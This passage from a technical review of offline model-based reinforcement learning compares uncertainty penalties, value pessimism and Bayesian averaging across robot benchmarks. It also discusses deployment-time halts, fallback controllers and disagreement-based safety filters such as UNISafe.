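With the penalty, the move on flat ground is worth 99 − 50 = 49. If the algorithm averages the two models' targets, the move at the cliff is worth 74.25 − 0.5 = 73.75. The policy therefore prefers the move at the cliff, although the move on flat ground is worth 99 whichever model is right. A larger weight doesn't fix this, because $\lambda$ would have to be 495 to cover the possible loss of 49.5 points at the cliff, and the penalty on flat ground would then be 4,950.

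The value-based methods described so far don't reliably distinguish the two cases either. CQL and EDAC don't use the models' predictions, so their pessimism depends only on whether the actions are familiar. COMBO makes the same deduction in both cases if the moves are equally common in the rollouts and equally rare in the recordings. RAVL makes no deduction if its Q-functions have trained on all four predicted positions and agree on their values. At the cliff, it would average the two outcomes to get a value of about 74, treating the chance of falling as an ordinary risk.

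### MOBILE and disagreement about Bellman targets

MOBILE measures disagreement between models by its effect on the value estimate. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that penalties on next-state uncertainty, such as MOPO's, are only loose bounds on the error in the Bellman target. MOBILE computes a target from each model and penalizes the spread:

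$$u(s,a)=\operatorname{Std}_i\Big[r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P_i}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big]$$

On flat ground both targets are 99, so the penalty is zero. At the cliff the targets are 99 and 49.5, which have a mean of 74.25 and a standard deviation of 24.75. With a weight of 1, the penalized value is 74.25 − 24.75 = 49.5, the move's value if the hopper falls. The policy now prefers flat ground, where the value is still 99.

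A theorem that Akgül and colleagues quote shows why a precise penalty is useful. Suppose the penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ is always at least as large as the error in the Bellman target. Over $H$ steps, the policy then falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Every unnecessary penalty on the optimal route weakens this guarantee. If that route includes the move on flat ground, the disagreement penalty adds 100 points to the possible shortfall, while MOBILE's penalty adds none.

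MOBILE's penalty depends on the accuracy of its Q-function. If the Q-function has not yet learned about the cliff and values the two positions at 100 and 98, the penalty is about 1 point instead of 24.75. Like MOReL, MOBILE also cannot detect the error when all the models wrongly predict solid ground.

The penalty is also noisy because, according to Akgül and colleagues, MOBILE estimates the spread from only ten sampled next states. For normally distributed targets, a standard deviation estimated from ten samples is typically off by about a quarter. They argue that this noise slows training and forces users to choose larger penalties. Their alternative, MOMBO, passes a mean and a variance through each layer of the Q-network instead of sampling. In their experiments, it learned faster than the sampling methods and reached similar final performance.

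They also write MOBILE's penalty as a variance across sampled outcomes, whereas Sims and colleagues give a standard deviation across models. In a random environment such as the slippery patch, sampled outcomes differ in value even if the model is perfect, so a variance across samples would still penalize the landing, while a standard deviation of the models' average targets would not.

### How the signals compare

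| Method | What it doubts | Where the signal comes from | With a perfect model of a deterministic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOReL, MOPO | the predicted next state | the dynamics networks | vanishes |
| MOBILE | the effect of the next state on the return | the Q-function, applied to several models' predictions | vanishes |
| CQL | actions that are rare in the data | frequencies of recorded actions | unaffected, uses no model |
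| EDAC | values of unfamiliar actions | Q-functions trained on recordings | unaffected, uses no model |
| COMBO | pairs more common in rollouts than in the data | frequencies of imagined and recorded pairs | remains |
| RAVL | values of states reached only at the last step | Q-functions trained on rollouts and recordings | remains |

The Bellman update carries all these penalties back to earlier states in the same way. At $\gamma=0.99$, a 50-point penalty lowers the value of a state ten steps earlier by about 45, as long as the policy still takes the penalized action.

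The dynamics penalty for a given state-action pair is fixed once the models are trained, whereas a signal based on Q-functions changes throughout training and early on reflects their arbitrary starting values. The dynamics penalty also carries over if the user changes the task. When a half-cheetah's reward changes from running to jumping, the dynamics networks' disagreement about its next position stays the same, but the Q-functions have to be retrained from scratch.

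### Whether uncertainty estimates are too unreliable to use

Yu, Kumar and colleagues motivate COMBO by arguing that neural networks estimate uncertainty badly, especially when a task takes the policy away from the data. On the jumping half-cheetah and the ant that has to run at an angle, they found that a straight line fitted to MOPO's penalty predicted the model's true error poorly. They also compared average returns on these tasks, and success rates on a third task in which a robot arm has to close a door after learning from recordings of doors being opened.

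| Task | CQL | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah-jump | 741 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 5,309 |
| Ant-angle | 2,473 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,777 |
| Closing the door | 36.7% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 98.3% |

COMBO clearly performed best on two of the tasks, but the results don't establish why. The error test covered only the largest predicted variance, not disagreement, which MOReL uses. That variance could also rank errors usefully despite a poor straight-line fit. On ant-angle, MOPO scored close to zero without its penalty, so the penalty must have helped there. CQL, which is also pessimistic about values but has no model, did worst on all three tasks, so having a model apparently mattered more than whether the pessimism applied to values or dynamics.

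An experiment with camera images gives the argument more support. Trained on recordings of an expert opening a door, COMBO succeeded 96.7% of the time, while LOMPO, a method for images, never did. Both always succeeded when the recordings were more varied. LOMPO's failure may reflect its choice of measure more than a flaw in all uncertainty estimates, because it penalizes log-likelihood variance, one of the two measures that ranked errors poorly in Lu and colleagues' tests.

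*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) makes the narrower criticism that the scale of ensemble uncertainty varies so much that settings transfer poorly even between similar tasks. This criticism fits the evidence better, since disagreement often ranked errors well but underestimated their size.

Lu and colleagues replied that COMBO's advantage might come from implementation details instead of the failings of uncertainty estimates. Their tuned version of MOPO averaged 65.2 to COMBO's 64.1 and scored higher on seven of the 12 datasets, although the scores in the COMBO paper average 66.8. A dynamics penalty can therefore match COMBO, but the tuning required tests in the real environment, while COMBO's settings came from the data alone. For a user who cannot run such tests, the comparison favours COMBO, since the tuned method averaged only 49.0 with one setting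 for every dataset.

### Scores on the standard robots

Sims and colleagues list scores for all the main methods on D4RL. The table averages them over the four datasets for each robot.

| Method | Pessimism | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | values, no model | 54.6 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 61.6 |
| EDAC | values, no model | 65.5 | 84.7 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| COMBO | values, with a model | 59.5 | 78.9 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
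| RAVL | values, with a model | 72.5 | 83.8 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| MOPO | dynamics | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.5 | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | models' effect on values | 73.5 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

COMBO's scores come from its own paper. Lu and colleagues compare them with results on version 0 of the data, so COMBO's row may not be comparable with the others.

Neither kind of pessimism is consistently better. EDAC averages almost 6 points more than MOPO across twelve datasets, but the whole gap comes from the hopper's medium and medium-expert data, where EDAC leads by 39 and 29 points. Lu and colleagues' search over settings greatly improved MOPO on an earlier version of those two datasets, so poor settings may explain much of the difference.

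RAVL and EDAC share the same penalty, so comparing them shows what model rollouts add. RAVL scores 13 points higher on the half-cheetah's medium data and 14 higher on its mixed data, which fits the explanation that RAVL restricts actions less. On the hopper's medium data it scores 11 points lower, though with a standard deviation of 12. MOBILE has the highest average score, but RAVL is less than 3 points behind and takes about 70% less time to train.

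### A robot hand and other sparse rewards

Dynamics penalties did much worse on Adroit, a set of D4RL tasks in which a simulated hand repositions a pen or hammers a nail. Lu and colleagues compared MOPO and their tuned version of it with CQL on three datasets per task. The "human" data are demonstrations by people, and the "cloned" data add recordings of a policy that imitates them.

| Dataset | MOPO | Tuned dynamics penalty | CQL |
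|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, cloned | 5.4 | 23.0 | 39.2 |
| Pen, human | 6.2 | 19.0 | 37.5 |
| Pen, expert | 15.1 | 50.6 | 107.0 |
| Hammer, cloned | 0.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Hammer, human | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Hammer, expert | 6.2 | 23.3 | 86.7 |

CQL won on five of the six datasets, and by more than 50 points on both sets of expert data. Tuning raised MOPO's average from about 6 to 20, but CQL averaged 46. These tasks have sparse rewards and narrow data, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the model fails to predict the rewards accurately. If so, MOPO's low scores come from the model rather than the penalty, and a value penalty on the same model's rollouts might also do badly. Comparing CQL with MOPO can't show whether the model or the penalty is the cause, because CQL doesn't use a model.

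A dynamics penalty could keep a policy from solving a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, even if the model predicted that reward correctly. Suppose the exit is 200 steps away and reaching it earns 1 point. At $\gamma=0.99$, this is worth 0.13 at the start. A penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.87, so the route has a value of −0.73. If the policy can wait somewhere familiar without a penalty, it never heads for the exit. CQL's penalty is zero for a policy that takes recorded actions as often as the data policy did, so a recorded route to the exit would keep its value.

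### Choosing between them and combining them

Value pessimism without a model is a sensible choice when the recordings already show good behaviour and the model is hard to learn, as on Adroit, but a poor one when the task has changed, as CQL's score on the jumping half-cheetah shows. If the model is accurate and rollouts are short, RAVL addresses the more likely cause of failure. A dynamics penalty or a halt state is more useful when the model is doubtful and rollouts are long, because it can catch a wrong prediction that every Q-function would learn as correct. MOBILE's penalty suits states whose components have very different units or importance, as long as the Q-function is reliable.

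Combining the two kinds of pessimism makes sense when the model is imperfect and rollouts are short, because each can catch problems the other misses. RAVL would miss the wrongly predicted lunge, which MOReL's detector could flag. In the four-state chain with a perfect model, MOPO's penalty would be zero at the move to D, but RAVL's Q-functions would probably disagree about D's value. When Sims and colleagues combined the two on camera images, performance rose strongly on medium and medium-expert data, but less on the more diverse random and mixed data.

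With both penalties, the user has to set two strengths, and a state-action pair that triggers both may lose more value than its risk justifies. Fang and colleagues reduce this overlap by stopping rollouts that fail a plausibility test and penalizing the spread in value across models only for pairs that pass it. Their guarantee therefore requires the spread to reflect the true error only for those pairs, while MOBILE's requires it for all pairs.

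## Averaging over plausible models instead of penalizing disagreement

The methods described so far lower the value of whatever the data leave uncertain. A Bayesian method instead treats the ensemble as a sample of possible environments and trains one policy to do well on average across them. Once deployed, the policy can adapt to whichever model's predictions best match its observations.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a driver whose data come mostly from main roads. A pessimistic policy avoids a short side street because few recorded trips use it. An adaptive policy tries the street and turns back if conditions are bad.

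### The two objectives

A dataset $\mathcal D$ rarely determines the dynamics completely, so many models fit it. Let $\mathfrak M$ be the set of plausible models and $J(\pi,m)$ the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$. The pessimistic and Bayesian objectives are

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathfrak M} J(\pi,m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{m\sim P(m|\mathcal D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

The posterior $P(m|\mathcal D)$ is the probability of each model given the data. Researchers can't compute it exactly for neural networks, so they usually approximate it by training $N$ networks and giving each a probability of $1/N$. If both objectives use the same models, the Bayesian value of a policy is never below its pessimistic value, because an average is never below the minimum.

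In a known MDP, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Here the earlier steps of an episode also matter, because they are evidence about which model is correct. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy needs only the current state and a belief $b(m)$ over models, which it updates after each transition:

$$b'(m) \propto P_m(r,s'|s,a)\, b(m)$$

They call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which part of the state is hidden, and here the hidden part is which model is correct.

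### A crossing worth testing

The earlier risky-crossing example shows the difference. With $\gamma=0.9$, the safe route is worth 10 and a successful crossing is worth 18. Suppose two models are equally probable. The crossing succeeds in one model, but in the other it is blocked and the robot returns to the start one step later with no reward.

| Policy | Crossing works | Crossing blocked | Average | Worst case |
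|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe route | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep trying the crossing | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Try once, then take the safe route | 18 | 9 | 13.5 | 9 |

The pessimistic policy takes the safe route, which has the best worst case. The Bayesian policy tries the crossing once. It needs memory, since a policy that always acts the same way at the start would try a blocked crossing forever. A policy that picks each route with probability one half recovers some of the benefit, averaging about 11.5. Ghosh and colleagues give this as one justification for the random policies that many offline methods use.

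The belief update determines when the policy gives up. Suppose that even in the first model, the crossing fails one time in ten. After one failure, the probability of that model falls from 50% to 9%. A second attempt would be worth about 9.7, so the policy turns back.

The policy doesn't need an accurate belief in this case. If the crossing works with probability $p$, trying it once has an expected return of $18p+9(1-p)$, which is more than 10 whenever $p$ is above 1/9. A failed attempt scores only 1 point less than the safe route.

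Now suppose that failure drops the robot into a pit, where it earns nothing more and so can't use its memory of the failure to do better. Trying the crossing is worth $18p$, so it beats the alternative's 10 points only if $p$ is above 5/9, and a robot that fails loses all 10. If eight of ten models predict success, the Bayesian policy values the crossing at 14.4 and takes it. But if the true chance is only 40%, the crossing is worth 7.2, and the pessimistic policy does better by avoiding it.

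Averaging accounts for irreversible losses. With only five of the ten models predicting success, the Bayesian policy would value the crossing at 9 and avoid it too. But its decision depends on the proportion of models predicting success being roughly right. A disagreement threshold doesn't need that proportion, but it can't distinguish a blocked crossing from a pit if the predicted next states are equally far apart in both cases, and MOReL would avoid both.

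### The penalty as a softened worst case

Ni and colleagues relate existing forms of pessimism to the worst-case objective, which defines a robust MDP. For methods that avoid all unrecorded actions, the set $\mathfrak M$ contains every model that matches the data on recorded state-action pairs and sends all other pairs to an absorbing state with an arbitrary reward. In the worst of these models, that reward is $-r_{\max}$ at every step, so the absorbing state has value $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the same as HALT in MOReL's theorem.

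An uncertainty penalty corresponds to a soft robust MDP. An imagined adversary chooses the dynamics $m$ to hurt the policy, but pays a cost for departing from the true dynamics $m^*$. If the cost is $\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then for one state-action pair the adversary's problem has an exact solution:

$$\min_m\Big\{\mathbb E_{s'\sim m}[V(s')]+\eta D_{KL}(m\Vert m^*)\Big\}=-\eta\log\mathbb E_{s'\sim m^*}\big[e^{-V(s')/\eta}\big]$$

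For large $\eta$, this is approximately

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim m^*}[V(s')]-\frac{1}{2\eta}\operatorname{Var}_{s'\sim m^*}[V(s')]$$

The second term is an uncertainty penalty that grows as $\eta$ shrinks. A strong penalty can make the approximation more pessimistic than the worst case it is supposed to represent. Suppose two next states, with values 100 and 50, are equally likely. Their mean is 75 and their variance is 625. At $\eta=100$, the exact and approximate values are both 71.9. At $\eta=10$, the exact value is 56.9, but the approximation gives 43.8, which is lower than either outcome.

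The derivation penalizes variance in value, so it is closer to MOBILE's penalty than to MOPO's. That variance comes from randomness in the true dynamics, so the penalty is zero for a deterministic robot. Ni and colleagues substitute the ensemble for $m^*$ to penalize missing knowledge, but this mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. The derivation explains the form of the penalty but doesn't show that any particular measure of disagreement is the right one.

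### Training without a penalty

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, keeps a belief over value functions because they considered it infeasible to model the posterior over dynamics accurately in most applications. Trained on 1,000 mazes, it solved 79% of unseen ones, compared with 75% for a conservative version. With 200 training mazes, it solved 31% and the conservative version solved 23%. The gains on D4RL were minor, which they attribute to the data rarely being consistent with several distinct hypotheses.

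Ni and colleagues returned to dynamics models in December 2025, first testing the idea on a two-armed slot machine. All 1,000 recorded pulls used one arm, which paid out half the time, and the ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the other arm. With a sufficient penalty, the policy always chose the recorded arm. Without a penalty, it tried the other arm before settling on the better of the two. It therefore earned slightly less when the unrecorded arm was worse, but far more when that arm was much better.

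The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 128 networks and keeps the best 100. Each rollout continues from a recorded history and uses one network throughout. MOPO picks a new network at every step, so a policy with memory would have no consistent environment to identify. NEUBAY's policy is a recurrent network that uses its memory of the episode in place of an explicit belief.

NEUBAY still uses the disagreement threshold described earlier, but only to decide where to stop a long rollout, and it applies no penalty for stopping. To keep long rollouts stable, the dynamics networks use layer normalization, which rescales their internal signals to a fixed size. This limits how far one prediction can move the state, so drift grows at most in proportion to the rollout's length. Without layer normalization, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

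The table compares NEUBAY with the best other model-based method on each benchmark. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best other model-based average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL hopper, half-cheetah and walker | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, the same robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

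NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 low-quality datasets and five of the seven medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but only three of the 15 with narrow coverage. In the two largest mazes it scored almost zero, while the best method scored about 60.

The methods in these comparisons differ in many design choices. A better test of pessimism is to add a penalty to NEUBAY and change nothing else. The penalty is the disagreement, divided by its average on the recorded data, times one of the weights below.

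| Penalty weight | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets | Hopper, medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 54.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 52.2 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 105.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 64.8 |

On average, a small penalty made little difference on D4RL and a large one hurt performance. But on the hopper's medium dataset, which covers roughly one gait, the right penalty nearly doubled the score. Pessimism is evidently unnecessary on many of these datasets, but someone who can't test the policy has no sure way to tell which ones.

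The results support averaging more strongly than adaptation. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 75.8, but the whole drop came from the hopper's mixed data. The NeoRL average rose slightly without memory, to 66.8. Memory was essential in AntMaze, where the average over the four easier datasets fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without it. A robot that takes a wrong turn in a maze can go back, as in the blocked crossing.

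NEUBAY is still somewhat conservative. Its value targets use the lower of two estimates, and recorded transitions often get 50% to 80% of the training weight, compared with 5% of each batch in MOPO. Ni and colleagues say a larger share of real data limits overreliance on the model. They tuned this share and a learning rate for each dataset by testing in the real environment.

### Posterior sampling and hybrid beliefs

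Two methods from 2026, whose papers share a first author, also average over models, but their policies see only the current state and cannot adapt during an episode. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, propose PSPO, which has no uncertainty penalty. It draws models for its rollouts with probabilities

$$P(m_i)\propto \exp(-\beta F_i)$$

where $F_i$ is the mean squared difference between the current Q-function and the Bellman target that model $i$ gives. These weights measure agreement with the Q-function, which is not evidence about the environment. Suppose the Q-function already overvalues the hopper's lunge at 300. A model that wrongly predicts a recovery gives a target of $3+0.99\times300=300$, so it fits perfectly. A model that correctly predicts the fall gives a target of 3 and loses nearly all its weight.

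PSPO limits the damage by penalizing the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. Removing this penalty lowered the score on all 18 D4RL datasets tested, by 5% to 79%. The penalty is still a form of caution, though it doesn't depend on disagreement between models. The posterior also became very narrow in places. On the half-cheetah, it put most of the weight on one or two of PSPO's ten models, so there was little averaging left.

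PhyB, from Lin and colleagues' paper on hybrid Bayesian beliefs, is explicitly pessimistic. For each state-action pair, it takes ten models, keeps the five that predict the lowest next value, and averages them with weights proportional to $\exp(-q_i/\eta)$, where $q_i$ is the value model $i$ predicts. The adversary in the soft robust MDP uses the same exponential rule to shift probability towards bad outcomes. Lin and colleagues describe PhyB as a pessimistic variant of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible model at random and acts as if it were true.

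| Method | Source of caution | Adapts during an episode | Average, 12 D4RL datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | no explicit penalty | yes | 80.1 |
| PSPO | stays near recorded behaviour | no | 84.0 |
| PhyB | averages the lowest-value models | no | 81.7 |
| MOBILE | penalizes disagreement about values | no | 80.0 |

PSPO's imagined returns were consistently higher than its real ones and PhyB's were consistently lower, but their average scores over all 18 datasets were nearly the same, at 91.2 for PSPO and 91.0 for PhyB. A policy can evidently score well on D4RL whether or not its imagined return is a lower bound on its real return, so we can't tell from these scores whether pessimism is needed.

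The two sides also disagree about whether pessimism helps on low-quality data. Ni and colleagues found that heavy penalties significantly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets. The PhyB paper concludes that low-quality data need more pessimism, but its evidence is weaker. Shifting more weight to the lowest-value models raised the half-cheetah's score on random data by 3%, lowered the walker's by 5% and left the hopper's almost unchanged. On medium-expert data, PhyB did better with less pessimism. The hopper scored 119.9 when PhyB averaged all five models in a set of five, and 112.6 when it averaged the five lowest-value models in a set of twelve.

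PhyB was also tested on a currency-trading task with real randomness, which the D4RL robot tasks lack. It scored 101.6, against 64.7 for MOPO, but a simple model-free method that stays close to the recorded actions scored 100.4.

### What averaging requires of the ensemble

A Bayesian policy can adapt only to possibilities that the ensemble contains, because the belief update reweights the existing models by how well each predicted the latest transition and cannot add new ones. If all the networks share an error, every prediction may fail and leave the policy with no better model to use. Larger ensembles help to some extent: NEUBAY's D4RL average was 65.9 with five networks, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. However, adding networks doesn't make the proportion that predict an outcome a reliable estimate of its probability.

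Averaging also gives little weight to a prediction that only one network makes. If one network in 100 predicts that the crossing leads to the pit, the average value falls only from 18 to 17.8, and the policy crosses. MOReL's maximum pairwise difference would flag the crossing because of that one network. That caution is excessive if the network is wrong, but it could prevent a disaster if the other 99 share an error.

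Adaptation also requires that the agent be able to continue after its first mistake. A hopper that lunges and falls has learned that the lunge fails, but the episode is over. On a benchmark, the next episode starts with the robot upright again, so the agent loses only the rest of one episode's reward. Outside a benchmark, a fall may break the machine, and a patient can't restart a treatment from the beginning. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings that permit adaptation after deployment, and suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

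## What the halt state does once the policy is deployed

MOReL's HALT state exists only in the simulator used for training, so despite its name it does not stop a deployed robot that reaches unfamiliar states. The algorithm that Kidambi and colleagues describe returns only a policy, and they tested their policies in the environment without a detector. MOPO's penalty likewise exists only in the imagined reward. Neither method's finished policy measures disagreement, stops when it is high or requests help. Training has only made the policy favour actions that kept imagined rollouts in familiar regions, and a disturbance can still push the robot out of them.

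### A shove that the recordings do not contain

Suppose someone shoves the hopper so that its torso leans by 0.15 radians and is still tipping towards the limit of 0.2. No recorded hop looks like this. The four dynamics networks would probably disagree about the next state, but they don't run during deployment. The policy turns the current state into torques, as it does at every other step. Whether those torques keep the hopper from falling depends on how the policy network extrapolates.

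MOReL's training gives little reason to expect a good recovery. Each rollout ends at the first flagged state-action pair, so the policy gets no practice beyond that point. Even if a rollout reached the leaning state, if the detector flagged every action there, they would all lead to the same halt penalty and the policy would learn to choose by immediate reward alone. It would choose a lunge with a reward of 3 over a careful recovery step with a reward of 1. The policy therefore learns to avoid unknown regions but not how to leave them. MOPO's rollouts continue past uncertain steps, so its policy may practise recovering, but on the model's least reliable predictions.

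MOReL's theorem does not cover the shove either, because it concerns the environment that produced the recordings, where nobody pushed the hopper. *Policy-driven World Model Adaptation For Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies from offline model-based methods are often not robust in deployment, and that even small adversarial noise can significantly reduce their performance.

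### Real robots trained with a penalty

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, the source of the robot model that Singh later examined, took its penalty on network disagreement from simulation to hardware, using a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, and a humanoid, Unitree G1. To its authors' knowledge, it was the first work to do so for full-scale tasks on a physical robot.

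The dynamics model predicts each observation from the previous 32. The policy trains on 4,096 imagined rollouts in parallel, each 100 steps long. Li and colleagues replaced MOPO's soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update and is widely used in legged robotics.

The table gives normalized scores on the real ANYmal D for different mixtures of simulated and real training data.

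| Policy | Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with penalty | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Offline, with penalty | 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| Offline, with penalty | 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| Offline, with penalty | 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |
| Policy that collected the data | – | – | 0.79 |
| Online training in a tuned simulator | – | – | 0.88 |

The best mixture slightly outperformed a policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator. More real data made the results worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of failures and other risky behaviour in the real recordings, and a model trained on few falls has little basis for predicting them.

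With a penalty weight of 0.2, the physical robot had an unstable gait and often collided with things, despite high imagined rewards. At 1.0, it walked stably. At 2.0, it stood still or made small, ineffective movements, even when commanded to walk. It did this because its policy had learned to stay where the imagined penalty was low, not because a warning had triggered a halt state.

As far as the paper describes, model disagreement played no part in controlling the deployed robot. The policy's inputs are the body's velocities, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity, the joint positions and velocities, and the previous action. None of them measures uncertainty. The researchers did use a run-time safety rule while collecting real data, but it relied on the robot's position. If a random command would have taken the robot outside a rectangular area, the program drew another one, and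 after repeated failures it sent the robot back towards the centre.

### What a real halt would need

The deployed hopper would respond to disagreement only if an engineer kept the dynamics networks running alongside the policy. At each step, the networks would predict the result of the proposed action, and a program would compare their disagreement with a threshold before the motors moved. If the disagreement was too high, another controller would have to take over. *Back on Track* (2026) describes such an arrangement for robot arms, in which an external monitor triggers a fallback policy that makes a short correction and then returns control. All of this has to happen between actions, which are 8 milliseconds apart for the simulated hopper and 20 for ANYmal D.

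A threshold that works in training may be too strict for a deployed policy. If it flags one ordinary step in 1,000, it cuts some imagined episodes short in training, but it would stop a real hopper that acts every 8 milliseconds about every 8 seconds.

A deployed system can also check the model's predictions against what actually happened, which isn't possible in imagined rollouts. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the model's prediction with the state inferred from the next observation. It uses recent errors to set a range of plausible states, then evaluates safety using the worst state in that range. Comparing predictions with observations can reveal an error that all the networks share, though only after the robot has acted. In the shove example, disagreement would be low just before the shove because nothing in the hopper's state indicates that it is coming. One step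 later, the prediction would differ greatly from the observation.

### Stopping a rollout and stopping a robot

In the simulator, any state can transition to HALT in a single step, so a hopper halted in mid-air never hits the ground. A real hopper falls if the monitor cuts power to its motors in mid-air. It needs a controlled landing, so the fallback policy has to work in the same unfamiliar state that triggered the monitor.

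Stopping can also harm a patient. If a policy sets the doses of two HIV drugs, withdrawing both is a treatment decision that can let the virus multiply again. A more sensible fallback would be to keep the doses a doctor last approved and call the doctor. Kidambi and colleagues say that deploying a new policy in healthcare or industrial automation requires careful expert oversight, but MOReL does not provide it.

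*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of fallbacks for a robot with no acceptable action left. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for every state in its operating range. If that fails, it backs up to the last state that had an acceptable action, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control. The scheme depends on a braking manoeuvre that always works, which is more plausible for a slow wheeled robot than for a hopper in flight.

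Some systems already use disagreement to decide when to call a person. According to *FARM* (2026), EnsembleDAgger uses the variance of an ensemble's predictions to measure confidence, while ThriftyDAgger combines novelty with estimated risk to ration interventions. Handing over to a person suits slow tasks best, because if the operator needs one second to react, the hopper takes 125 steps in that time.

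Benchmark returns like those in the MOReL and MOPO papers are weak evidence of how well such a system works. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting missed alarms, failed handovers, how often a fallback was available, unnecessary interventions and the resulting loss of performance.

### A filter that uses disagreement at run time

UNISafe, a system from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy's *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), does monitor disagreement during operation. It checks each action proposed by a policy or a human operator and can override it. A world model (a dynamics model that works from camera images) compresses the images into a list of numbers called the latent state, $z$. On the robot arm, an ensemble of five small networks then predicts the next latent state. Their disagreement, $u$, is the entropy, or spread, of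 their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The subtraction removes most of the noise that all the networks predict, so $u$ mainly reflects missing knowledge.

UNISafe counts two things as failures: states that a classifier recognizes from labelled examples, such as a fallen block, and transitions whose disagreement exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. It combines them in a safety margin that is negative for either kind of failure:

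$$\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell_z(z),\ c(\epsilon-u)\}$$

Here $\ell_z$ is the classifier's margin and $c$ is a positive constant. Training in the world model then produces a safety value, which without discounting is

$$V(z,u)=\min\Big\{\ell(z,u),\ \max_a V(z',u')\Big\}$$

The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the margins along the safest path are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the value at the start is −0.2, even though the current state looks safe. Later rewards could offset the failure in an ordinary return, but they cannot raise a minimum. Because the value accounts for future states, the filter can intervene while high disagreement is still avoidable. The same training also produces a fallback policy that picks the safest action.

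In the version with an explicit halt, UNISafe chooses among three responses:

$$\begin{cases}\text{take the proposed action} & \text{if its predicted next state has } V>\delta\\ \text{take the fallback action} & \text{if not, and disagreement about the fallback is at most } \epsilon\\ \text{HALT} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is a small safety margin. This HALT is a real stop, at which the system should ask for human help. It is the last resort, for cases where even the fallback's outcome is uncertain.

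Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to control how often a rule misjudges new data of the same kind. For a real robot arm playing Jenga, they took the 90th percentile of disagreement in each of 30 held-out recordings and set $\epsilon$ to the 28th smallest value. With at least 90% probability, a new recording of the same kind then has at least 90% of its steps below $\epsilon$. This limits false alarms but does not measure how many dangerous steps the threshold will catch.

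The most relevant experiment tested whether a penalty during training makes such a filter unnecessary. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues trained a policy offline with LOMPO, using UNISafe's disagreement measure as the penalty, then ran it with and without the filter. They also tested a policy trained online with Dreamer, a standard world-model method. The hard setting varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

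| Policy and setting | Failed, no filter | Failed, UNISafe | Unfinished, no filter | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, normal | 41% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Dreamer, hard | 52% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| LOMPO, normal | 63% | 26% | 1% | 33% |
| LOMPO, hard | 95% | 36% | 0% | 23% |

The penalized policy failed far more often without the filter, so its training had not made it safe. But the paper reports only one penalty weight, and the filter also had a failure classifier, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of checking disagreement at run time. In the normal setting, most of the failures the filter prevented became unfinished attempts, and LOMPO's success rate rose only from 36% to 41%. In the hard setting, it rose from 5% to 41%.

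The Jenga experiment isolates the effect of disagreement better. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. With a filter that recognized only known failures, 82% of the replays ended in failure, compared with 8% for UNISafe. The replayed actions did not adapt to the filter's corrections, so the test measures how well UNISafe prevents collapse but not whether the arm can finish the task.

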